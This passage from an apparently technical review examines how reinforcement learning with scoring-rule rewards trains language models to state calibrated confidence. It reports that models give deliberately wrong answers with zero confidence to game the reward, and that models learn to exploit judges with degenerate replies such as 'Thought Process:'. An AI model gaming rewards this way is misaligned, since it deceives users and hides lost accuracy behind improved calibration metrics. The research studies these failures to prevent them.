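- BigMath contains mathematics problems, which they sorted by how often Llama 3.1 8B solves them.
- DeepMath-103K contains harder mathematics problems, sorted by GPT-4o's difficulty ratings.
- HotpotQA provides ten paragraphs with each question, two of which contain the necessary facts.
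- In modified HotpotQA, two paragraphs are missing. Easy questions keep both relevant paragraphs, medium questions keep one, and hard questions keep neither, so the model must rely on what it already knows.

The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on easy, medium and hard questions after 500 training steps. HotpotQA's test set contains only questions labeled hard.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | Modified HotpotQA | HotpotQA |
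|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.95 / 0.75 / 0.32 | 0.53 / 0.39 / 0.42 | 0.63 / 0.43 / 0.21 | 0.66 |
| With Brier, weight 1 | 0.95 / 0.75 / 0.31 | 0.51 / 0.38 / 0.40 | 0.63 / 0.42 / 0.20 | 0.65 |
| With Brier, weight 2 | 0.95 / 0.75 / 0.32 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.53 / 0.23 / 0.10 | 0.65 |
| With logarithmic, weight 1 | 0.94 / 0.70 / 0.27 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.20 / 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.65 |
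| With logarithmic, weight 0.19 | 0.95 / 0.74 / 0.31 | 0.53 / 0.41 / 0.43 | 0.63 / 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.65 |

The results on modified HotpotQA closely follow the theory. At weight 2, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. The logarithmic penalty, which has a higher threshold, reduced accuracy more at every level. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

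But the theory doesn't explain why BigMath barely changed. The model solves only a third of BigMath's hard problems, so at weight 2 it should have given up on most of them. Tan and colleagues leave open when hacking occurs in practice. In their results, the damage varies with average accuracy over the whole question set. With correctness-only training, accuracy was 0.67 on BigMath and 0.66 on HotpotQA, both above the threshold of 0.5, but 0.42 on both DeepMath and modified HotpotQA. Perhaps training mostly strengthens or weakens a general tendency to try, which survives if trying raises the reward on most questions. The model also separated its right and wrong answers less well on DeepMath, which may be why it gave up on every question there but only on some in modified HotpotQA. Four question sets are too few to test either idea.

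The other models also support the theory, but with smaller effects. On modified HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B scored 0.67, 0.43 and 0.21 with correctness-only reward and 0.65, 0.32 and 0.14 with the Brier penalty at weight 2. Even a weight of 1 slightly lowered its scores on the harder questions, to 0.40 and 0.19. Its DeepMath results are weak evidence about hacking because badly formatted replies distorted them. Correctness-only training scored 0.45 there, against 0.79 for the hackable logarithmic reward.

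A developer may want a medical assistant to give up on some questions rather than guess, and Tan and colleagues note that abstaining can be more responsible than speculating. But a penalty weight of 2 introduces this behavior whether or not the developer intended it, and it rewards a made-up wrong answer as much as an open refusal.

### Hacking improves the calibration measures

The usual measures of confidence don't reveal the problem. These are the overall results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on modified HotpotQA:

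| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 | −0.13 |
| With Brier, weight 1 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| With Brier, weight 2 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| With logarithmic, weight 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC all improve as accuracy falls, because it is easy to assign an intentionally wrong answer a confidence near 0 and rank it below a correct one. But the average reward of Damani and colleagues, shown in the last column, falls with the hacking.

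A developer can see the loss of accuracy only by comparing the model with one trained on a correctness-only reward. Before reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy on this set was 0.28 and its ECE was 0.53. After training at weight 2, they were 0.29 and 0.04. A developer who compared only these two versions would see slightly higher accuracy and much better calibration. A second run with the correctness-only reward would show that the model could have reached an accuracy of 0.42.

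Damani and colleagues warned that larger models trained only for calibration might give deliberately wrong answers. According to Tan and colleagues, Damani's team found no concrete evidence of this in its own experiments with hackable rewards. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that existing methods of training for calibration lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B. Reward hacking may be the cause, but accuracy can also fall when the goals of accuracy and calibration interfere with each other during training.

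### Rewards that lean towards over- or underconfidence

All strictly proper rewards have the same optimum, but they differ in how much they penalize missing it. Under the Brier reward, stating a confidence 0.2 too high loses as much reward as stating one 0.2 too low. Tan and colleagues construct two families of safe rewards without this symmetry. "Overconfidence-k" penalizes confidence that is too high less than confidence that is too low, and "underconfidence-k" does the reverse. As k grows, overconfidence-k approaches the correctness-only reward and underconfidence-k approaches the Brier-log hybrid.

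The table shows how much expected reward a model loses by stating a confidence of 0.9 or 0.5 when its true chance of being correct is 0.7. The other columns give Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's average confidence minus its accuracy, both after training, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Reward | Loss at 0.9 | Loss at 0.5 | BigMath | DeepMath | Modified HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | +0.32 | +0.57 | +0.55 |
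| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | +0.18 | +0.08 | +0.23 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | +0.04 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Brier, weight 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 | −0.04 | −0.04 | +0.06 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.05 |

Overconfidence declines down the table, as Tan and colleagues predicted, but most of the decline happens in the first three rows, where the penalties are so small that they give the model little incentive to correct its initial overconfidence. Overconfidence doesn't decline steadily across the last four rewards, and on modified HotpotQA the most balanced result comes from a reward meant to favor overconfidence.

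Tan and colleagues explain the lean by saying that a model unsure of its true chance of being right will err on the side that loses less reward, but this can't be the whole reason. The expected reward p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c) is linear in p, so a model that thinks its chance is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9 should state the average, 0.7, under any proper reward. A lean can arise if the model can't control its stated number precisely. If its reports scatter by 0.2 around the intended value, aiming lower earns more expected reward under the hybrid. A lean can also arise if training stops before reaching the optimum.

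Large errors in opposite directions can average out to near zero. On BigMath, the model trained with the Brier reward at weight 1 was underconfident by 0.09 on easy problems and overconfident by 0.19 on hard ones.

### A safe reward that lost accuracy

The Brier-log hybrid passes the test for safe rewards, but its accuracy on DeepMath was only 0.26, compared with 0.42 for correctness-only reward. Accuracy was lower at every difficulty level (0.33, 0.23 and 0.29, compared with 0.53, 0.39 and 0.42). On the other three datasets, the hybrid lowered accuracy by at most 0.02.

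This may be because the guarantee compares honest reports, and the model's reports are far from honest at the start of training. Before reinforcement learning, it got 16% of DeepMath problems right and stated an average confidence of 0.93. Such an answer has an expected reward of −1.30 under the hybrid and −0.57 under the Brier reward, while giving up with a confidence of 0 earns about 0 under both. The model can escape the penalty by becoming honest or by giving up, and at p = 0.16 an honest attempt earns barely more than giving up. It earns 0.01 under the hybrid and 0.03 under the Brier reward, compared with 0.16 under correctness-only reward. Underconfidence-4, the next closest to the hybrid, also lost some accuracy (0.39), which fits this explanation. But the published tables give one result per reward, so the cause could also be an unlucky training run.

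### When the grader makes mistakes

As in the earlier example of randomly reversed verdicts, the best confidence to state is the chance that the grader accepts the answer. If the grader passes a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones, this is

c = a + (1 − a − b) p

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, use this model in a review of 58 studies of grader errors. If a grader passes 10% of wrong answers and rejects no correct ones, a model that is right 60% of the time learns to report a confidence of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. The table adds two graders with error rates measured on MATH500. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, while a language model judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

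| True chance of being right | 10% of wrong answers pass | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The judge overrates weak answers by a lot and underrates strong ones. If a developer then tests the model with the same judge, the stated 0.44 will match the judge's acceptance rate of 0.44, and the developer won't notice the error.

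This kind of noise harms training for accuracy much less than training for confidence. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% without errors. Accuracy fell only slightly because correct answers still receive higher rewards on average. But with the same error rate, the best confidence for an answer with a 0.9 chance of being right is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, and for an answer with a 0.2 chance it is 0.44. Answers that are more likely to be right still get higher confidence, but every value falls between 0.4 and 0.6.

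*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes that even accuracy tolerates noise. It distinguishes faulty checkers, which it says can often be fixed, from wrong answer keys, and it rechecks the wrong labels in its experiments to make sure none are accidentally correct. Wrong keys could especially harm calibration if a similar model produced them. The keys would then repeat the trained model's own misconceptions, and a proper reward would teach it to state them with high confidence.

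If the error rates are known and don't depend on the answer, one can reverse the formula to get p = (c − a)/(1 − a − b), which turns 0.64 back into 0.6. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a correction for the related problem of measuring accuracy with an unreliable judge. But error rates can change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger one's. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter, so a single correction would fail for both.

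A judge's worst errors are those that a model can learn to trigger. Some judges approve a reply that consists only of a colon. In one training run, 94% of replies turned into the words "Thought Process:", and in another study, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty replies. Adding a Brier term to the reward would not prevent this. If a phrase always passes, the combined reward is highest when the model writes it with a confidence of 1. The theorem of Damani and colleagues still holds, but the reward now favors the answer most likely to pass the judge rather than the one most likely to be right. In confidence reward hacking, by contrast, the model gives a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. The experiments in this paragraph measured accuracy, so the effect on stated confidence is inferred from the reward.

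Researchers who train stated confidence have mostly tried to avoid grader errors. Damani and colleagues found that these errors could destabilize training on mathematics, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. For HotpotQA they required an exact match with the reference answer, which rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Tan and colleagues instead accept answers whose wording overlaps enough with the reference. They also dropped yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions from DeepMath because the reference answers often had the wrong format. They prompt the two newer models to consider "ambiguities in answer or grading" when stating a confidence. That is sensible if the aim is a good score, but a user wants to know whether the answer is true.

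Many subjects have no exact checker, so developers must rely on a judge. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that the judge's own scores should be calibrated, so that about 80% of the replies it scores at 0.8 are correct. If the reward uses squared error to compare the model's stated confidence with the judge's score, instead of with a yes-or-no verdict, the model's best report is the judge's average score for that kind of answer. This average equals the true success rate if the judge is calibrated on that kind of answer, not just on average across all answers. The paper stresses that the judge must also stay calibrated as the model changes, even though training keeps favoring replies that the judge scores too high.

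## How the training algorithm can undo a sound scoring rule

A model trained with a proper scoring rule can still end up miscalibrated if the training algorithm distorts the reward. Working out which stated confidence earns the highest expected reward can help identify the cause. If that confidence differs from the true probability, the problem is in the reward, and a better algorithm would still train the model toward the wrong confidence. If the two match but training settles on another value, the problem is in the optimizer, and a different scoring rule may not help.

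### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's advantage formula subtracts the group's average reward, then divides by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that only the division changes the objective, and that subtracting the average is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to comparing each reply with the average of the others.

With a correctness-only reward, dividing by the standard deviation only changes how much weight each question gets. If a model solves a question with probability p, its rewards have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by this multiplies the rewards by 3.3 on questions the model solves 10% or 90% of the time, and by 2 on those it solves half the time. The correct answer still earns more than the wrong one on every question. But with a reward for confidence, the division can change which confidence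 level earns the most.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) demonstrated this for forecasts of random events. The model gives the probability of an event, such as a particular result of an experiment, and all replies in a group are scored against the same outcome. Suppose the true probability is 0.7, half the replies give 0.7, the other half give 0.9, and the reward is the logarithmic score.

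| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for stating 0.7 | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| Reward for stating 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 |
| Lead of 0.7 over 0.9 | −0.251 | +1.099 | +0.154 |
| The same lead after the division | −2 | +2 | −0.8 |

The honest report scores slightly lower than the report of 0.9 when the event happens and much higher when it doesn't, so it scores 0.154 higher on average. But in a group split evenly between two rewards, the division always turns the higher one into an advantage of +1 and the lower one into −1, regardless of the size of the gap. The report of 0.9 scores higher 70% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training reinforces it.

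For large groups, Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate formula for the expected advantage of stating c:

p × (r(c, 1) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) × (r(c, 0) − μ₀)/σ₀

Here r(c, 1) is the reward if the event happens, μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards in that case, and the terms with 0 apply if it doesn't happen. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, show that this is equivalent, at each step, to training on the original score with a different true probability:

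distorted target = (p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀)

In the example, σ₁ is 0.126 and σ₀ is 0.549, so the model trains as if the event had a probability of 0.91. This target changes as the model's reports change. Once the replies are split between 0.9 and 0.99, it rises to 0.98. If they are split between 0.4 and 0.6, the two standard deviations are equal and the target is 0.7, the event's actual probability. The distortion therefore begins when reports gather on one side of 0.5 and reinforces itself as they approach the end of the scale. Switching to the Brier score barely helps, lowering the target in the original example only to 0.90. Bereket and Leskovec calculated advantages for the Brier score and saw the same pattern, but they trained models only with the logarithmic score.

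Their first experiment used 10,000 invented questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen rate of "yes" answers. The model was a table that learned, for each category, how often to state each probability from 0.01 to 0.99. In the second experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B on results from a CRISPR screen, in which biologists suppress individual genes and measure the effect on cells. The model had to state the probability that suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. They compared GRPO with PPO and with RLOO, which compares each reply's reward with the average reward of the other replies and doesn't divide the difference by the rewards' standard deviation.

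| Algorithm | ECE, invented questions | AUROC, invented questions | ECE, CRISPR | AUROC, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the invented questions, GRPO taught the model to state 0.99 for every category with a rate above 0.5 and 0.01 for every other category. A forecaster who does this is 99% confident but right only 75% of the time, which accounts for the ECE of 0.24. AUROC, which here compares forecasts for events that happened with forecasts for events that didn't, fell because the model gave the same forecast for a category with a rate of 0.55 as for one with a rate of 0.95. Accuracy, with forecasts rounded to yes or no, was nearly the same for all four algorithms, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would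 have missed the problem.

Bereket and Leskovec also ruled out the limit that PPO and GRPO place on the size of each update as a cause, since even very tight limits made no difference to calibration. The CRISPR figure for GRPO is somewhat pessimistic, because they evaluated all models late in training, when GRPO's score on validation data had been falling for a long time. Stopping earlier would have given a better GRPO model, but only by interrupting the drift.

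Ye and colleagues extend the analysis to events with more than two possible outcomes, where the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search news articles and forecast events. The division worsened the model's proper scores but hardly changed how often the outcome it rated most likely was correct.

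### When each answer has its own outcome

The derivation above relies on a standard deviation that depends on a single shared outcome, so it doesn't apply directly to a model that rates its own answers. Such a model's replies in a group can contain different answers, some right and some wrong, and GRPO divides all their rewards by the same standard deviation.

The bias still appears, in a weaker form, when the reward combines correctness and Brier score, R = z − (c − z)². Suppose each group has eight replies, each with a 0.7 chance of being correct, and four state a confidence of 0.7 while four state 0.9. Without the division, the replies that state 0.7 score 0.04 higher on average. With the division, the replies that state 0.9 score 0.10 higher, averaged over all possible numbers of correct replies.

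The reversal comes from groups in which all eight replies are correct, although these make up only 6% of groups. Their rewards are 0.91 and 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and dividing by that turns a lead of 0.08 into a lead of 2. In mixed groups, right and wrong answers receive very different rewards, so the standard deviation is between about 0.5 and 0.9, and the effect of confidence stays small after the division. Without the all-correct groups, a stated confidence of 0.7 would keep a slight lead. The problem should be worse on easy questions, since a model with a 0.9 chance of success gets all eight replies right 43% of the time.

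*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, describes an extreme case in which seven of eight rewards are equal and the eighth is slightly higher. The eighth reply then gets an advantage of 2.47, however small the difference. In confidence training, this could happen when all eight replies are correct and one states a confidence of 0.91 while the rest state 0.90. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that dividing by the standard deviation does harm when rewards are noisy and close together but has little effect when they are sparse and noise-free.

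Some versions of GRPO discard groups in which every reply is correct or every reply is wrong. This removes the inflated advantages but introduces an error in the opposite direction. With groups of eight, a model that solves a question 90% of the time has an accuracy of only 82% in the groups that remain, and one that solves it 10% of the time has an accuracy of 18%. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyzes this effect for correctness rewards and proves that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove it. A model trained to match these filtered outcomes would be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones.

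Experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't show how large the bias is for stated confidence. Tan and colleagues trained without the division and got well-calibrated models under the combined reward with a Brier weight of 1, but they didn't repeat the training with the division.

The evidence is more direct for models that choose whether to answer. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, put a required accuracy in the prompt and used Kalai and colleagues' exam-style rule, which penalises errors more as that threshold rises. An earlier project had tried this with GRPO, but the threshold had no effect on its model's behaviour because most groups of replies contain only one or two different rewards. If six of eight replies are correct and two are wrong, their advantages are +0.58 and −1.73 whether the penalty for an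 error is 1 point or 9.

After removing the division, they obtained a model that abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at a threshold of 0.9. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the required 90%. To get this result, they also had to keep the large penalties at high thresholds from dominating training, which can happen because the size of each update depends on the size of the rewards without the division. They gradually shrank all rewards at high thresholds during training, which doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

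### Confidence values that the model rarely tries

Even an algorithm that preserves the scoring rule's optimum may fail to reach it. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce confidence values that the model writes, and Wang and colleagues found that models start with a very narrow range. They sampled ten replies to each of a set of mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Each model used a few high numbers for most replies, including the wrong ones, and stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of all replies.

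To see why this persists, suppose the model chooses from a list of confidence values and states value i with probability πᵢ. Training adjusts an internal score for each value, and the higher the score, the more often the model states that value. For a given answer, the expected reward changes with the score of value i at the rate

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J),

where uᵢ is the expected reward for stating that value and J is the model's current average reward. A value that the model states 1% of the time therefore gets only a hundredth of the push that its reward would otherwise justify.

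Suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of being right, and the model states a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of its replies and 0.3 in the other 1%. Under the Brier score, the push toward 0.3 is 0.004. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.106, about 25 times as strong. Learning is also erratic in practice, because 92% of groups of eight replies wouldn't contain 0.3.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a narrow confidence range puts a lower limit on the expected Brier score. If a model never reports confidence below 0.8, its expected score on an answer with a 0.3 chance of success is at least 0.3 × 0.7 + (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.46. The scoring rule still gives 0.3 the best expected score, but the model doesn't learn to report it within the available training time.

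Qwen3-8B was trained with a reward that combined correctness and the Brier score, and in separate runs with two other confidence rewards. Across the three runs, ECE fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but AUROC also fell, from between 0.71 and 0.74 to between 0.64 and 0.68. On average, the eight replies to a question contained at most about five different confidence values. The models' confidence had moved closer to their overall accuracy without getting better at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

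Discrimination looked better in the final tests than during training. On eight sets of mathematics problems, the model trained with the combined reward had an average AUROC of 0.82, up from 0.72 before training. The gap between the training and test results may be due to the choice of questions, since training discarded problems that the model always or never solved, and these are the easiest to tell apart. Concentration evidently slows the learning of discrimination but doesn't prevent it.

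The effect on calibration is clearer when two test sets differ in difficulty. The trained model solved 91% of the problems in MATH500 but only 52% of those in MinervaMath, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems. Its accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on MinervaMath, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. As a result, ECE was 0.08 on MATH500 and 0.23 on MinervaMath.

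### Widening the range before reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues propose CalibSFT, a round of supervised fine-tuning that teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. The target confidence for a reply is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the reply's own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, a correct reply gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. The average target is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, so a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones still does best by stating 0.6. A model that could tell them apart perfectly would learn to state 0.8 and 0.3, and reinforcement learning would still have to move those values to 1 and 0.

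Because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1, Wang and colleagues balanced the training examples by drawing 349 replies for each of 100 target values. Balancing changes how often each target occurs, so the guarantee about the average target no longer strictly holds. In a direct comparison, balancing made the Brier score slightly worse (0.173 against 0.166) but reduced the share of replies at the two ends of the scale from 76% to 14%. The model learns confidence from all the selected replies, but reasoning and answers only from the correct ones, so that it doesn't imitate its own mistakes.

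They tested the remedy, CalibSFT, with five existing methods. RLCR is the combined reward of Damani and colleagues. ReDoubt first trains for accuracy and then rewards confidence with the logarithmic score. CoCA has the model state its confidence before it answers. DCPO rewards the answer and the confidence separately, and C3RL uses whole numbers from 0 to 9. Each cell gives the result without and with CalibSFT, averaged over eight question sets.

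| Method | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| ReDoubt | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| CoCA | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| C3RL | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.17 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

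Every average improved, and accuracy rose slightly. For RLCR on mathematics, CalibSFT cut the share of replies using the three most common confidence values from 68% to 21%. Repeating the RLCR and DCPO runs with three random seeds gave very similar results. In the individual question sets, ECE fell in 61 of 80 cases. Some of the exceptions were still improvements. On DROP, a reading test, DCPO's ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.14, but its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.76. The original ECE was so low because the model's confidence clustered around its average accuracy.

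The wider range may not be what produces these gains, because CalibSFT also gives the model 34,900 examples of well-chosen confidence, drawn from 1.8 million sampled replies, and these could improve calibration on their own. Fine-tuning alone reduced ECE on mathematics from 0.34 to 0.14. But it lowered AUROC on other subjects from 0.66 to 0.61, and reinforcement learning afterwards raised it to more than 0.71 for four of the five methods. That fits the claim that reinforcement learning can improve discrimination once the model uses enough different values.

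### Whether accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* proposes a third way training can fail. It argues that when a model is overconfident, updates that improve accuracy tend to worsen calibration and vice versa, so a single reward for both will compromise one of them.

The argument looks at a model's average confidence over its possible replies to one question. It assumes that this average exceeds the model's accuracy and that correct replies tend to carry higher confidence than wrong ones. Raising accuracy then means making correct replies more likely, which also raises average confidence. Lowering average confidence means making high-confidence replies less likely, and these are more often correct. In the paper's notation, with R for correctness, φ for confidence and ℓ for the calibration loss, the two gradients have the inner product

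−(∂ℓ/∂c) × Cov(R, φ),

which is negative under both assumptions. A negative inner product means that the two updates work against each other.

However, the proof treats accuracy as fixed when it differentiates the calibration loss, which compares average confidence with accuracy. Suppose a model gives a correct reply with confidence 0.9 half the time and a wrong reply with confidence 0.7 otherwise. Its accuracy is 0.5 and its average confidence is 0.8, a gap of 0.30. If training raises the probability of the correct reply to 60%, average confidence rises to 0.82, but accuracy rises to 0.6, so the gap shrinks to 0.22. With squared error, improving accuracy in this way never increases the gap in an overconfident model. Including the missing term for the change in accuracy replaces Cov(R, φ) with Cov(R, φ) − Var(R), which can't be positive because confidence lies between 0 and 1.

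The argument also doesn't apply to the combined reward of Damani and colleagues, which scores each reply separately. In the example, the Brier penalty is 0.01 for the correct reply and 0.49 for the wrong one, so the correct reply scores better on both parts of the reward.

Interference more plausibly comes from GRPO giving every token in a reply the same advantage. If a correct and a wrong reply state the same confidence c, the correct one gets 2c more under the combined reward. The difference is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9, but only 0.2 at 0.1. A model that accurately reports low confidence on hard questions therefore gets a weaker signal about which of its answers are right. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards largely cancels this effect, which is a reason to keep it when training the answer, even though it distorts the confidence. In practice, dropping the division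 seems to do little harm, because Tan and colleagues did so and the combined reward still barely lowered accuracy.

DCPO, the method that *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* introduces, avoids the shared advantage. The model writes its reasoning and answer first and its confidence after a marker. The tokens before the marker get an advantage based only on correctness, and the confidence tokens get one based on

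reward for confidence = −|c − (0.5 × group accuracy + 0.5 × z)|,

where z is 1 if the reply is correct and 0 if it isn't, and group accuracy is the share of correct replies among eight. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over five sets of mathematics problems. The last three rows change one part of DCPO at a time.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.44 |
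| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.37 |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 56.5% | 0.14 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.13 |
| DCPO, compared only with group accuracy | 60.5% | 0.21 |
| DCPO, compared only with the reply's own correctness | 58.7% | 0.14 |
| DCPO, one shared advantage | 57.3% | 0.26 |

DCPO had the best accuracy and the lowest ECE, and sharing one advantage clearly made it worse. But how much accuracy RLCR sacrifices depends on the baseline. The model trained only on correctness scored 60.4% when the prompt didn't ask for its confidence and 57.4% when it did. RLCR loses almost four points against the first figure and less than one against the second. Its losses were larger elsewhere. On MATH500, Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.3% after correctness-only training, 28.8% with RLCR and 36.5% with DCPO.

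Wang and colleagues didn't find the conflict when they trained the same model, Qwen3-8B, on problems from the same collection. On their eight sets of mathematics problems, accuracy was 64.2% after correctness-only training, 65.3% with RLCR and 64.7% with DCPO. DCPO had a slightly lower ECE than RLCR (0.12 against 0.14) but also a lower AUROC (0.78 against 0.82). Any loss of accuracy from a combined reward therefore seems to depend on the training setup, although the proof suggests a general rule.

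DCPO's reward for confidence is also flawed, because it uses the absolute difference that Tan and colleagues criticized as improper. Suppose a model has a 0.7 chance of success on a question and can't tell which of its answers are right. In a large group, the target is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.85 for correct replies and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for wrong ones. The average absolute difference between stated confidence and target is smallest at the median target, which is 0.85 because most replies are correct. The best confidence to state is therefore 0.85, although the true probability is 0.7. With a 0.3 chance of success, it is 0.15. The DCPO paper's theorem about separate training assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover this reward.

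Comparing confidence only with group accuracy gave a higher ECE, 0.21, even though the median of that target is close to the success rate. This is probably because the model can't predict exactly how hard each question is. If it solves most of a set of similar-looking questions every time and fails at the rest, the median success rate is 1, and absolute error again rewards certainty. Squaring the difference would fix both versions, because the best confidence to report would then be the average target, which equals the success rate. DCPO also divides its confidence rewards by their standard deviation, so a developer who wants the benefit of separate advantages would need to use squared error in the reward and remove that division from the optimizer for the confidence tokens.

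## Measured results of training on scoring-rule rewards

Damani and colleagues reported the most detailed test of a scoring-rule reward in a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference. They used the combined reward of correctness and Brier score and left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a known cause of miscalibration.

### The combined reward on familiar and unfamiliar questions

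Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from a modified HotpotQA. Many of the questions lacked some of the paragraphs needed to answer them, so the model often had to guess. It wrote 32 replies to each question, each containing reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence. In a separate run, they trained the same model on 15,000 mathematics problems.

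For comparison, they trained a model on the same questions with a correctness-only reward. To get its stated confidence, they added an unfinished sentence after its answer, which it had to complete with a number from 0 to 100. They also derived confidence in its answers in four other ways: from two full language models trained as classifiers, a linear probe, and the token probability of the answer. The table gives ECE, with AUROC in parentheses. The first two columns of figures are for training on HotpotQA, and the last two are for training on mathematics.

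| Source of confidence | HotpotQA | Six other sets | Mathematics | Five other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.53 (0.54) | 0.40 (0.54) | 0.39 (0.56) | 0.45 (0.53) |
| Correctness-only reward, stated | 0.37 (0.50) | 0.46 (0.50) | 0.26 (0.47) | 0.49 (0.52) |
| The same, classifier with logarithmic loss | 0.07 (0.66) | 0.24 (0.58) | 0.10 (0.78) | 0.33 (0.55) |
| The same, classifier with Brier loss | 0.09 (0.65) | 0.33 (0.60) | 0.10 (0.78) | 0.27 (0.57) |
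| The same, linear probe | 0.10 (0.55) | 0.38 (0.53) | 0.13 (0.65) | 0.30 (0.53) |
| The same, token probability | 0.36 (0.72) | 0.42 (0.60) | 0.26 (0.52) | 0.43 (0.52) |
| Combined reward, stated | 0.03 (0.69) | 0.21 (0.68) | 0.10 (0.67) | 0.25 (0.60) |

As the introduction showed, the HotpotQA-trained model's ECE was seven times as high on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones, though it ranked answers about as well on both. Its ECE on unfamiliar questions was still only about half that of the untrained model.

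The classifiers did almost as well on HotpotQA but lost about half of their discrimination on the other datasets. The main advantage of the combined reward is therefore that it generalizes better to other datasets. Damani and colleagues suggest this is partly because a single model can use the same internal representations to answer a question and to rate the answer.

The sevenfold gap did not appear in two other models given the same HotpotQA training. OLMo-2-7B ended with an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.20 on the other sets. Qwen3-8B was better calibrated on the other sets (0.17) than on HotpotQA (0.23). Out-of-domain ECE was similar in all three models, between 0.17 and 0.21, so the ratio varied mostly because in-domain ECE did.

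### Opposite errors on easy and hard questions

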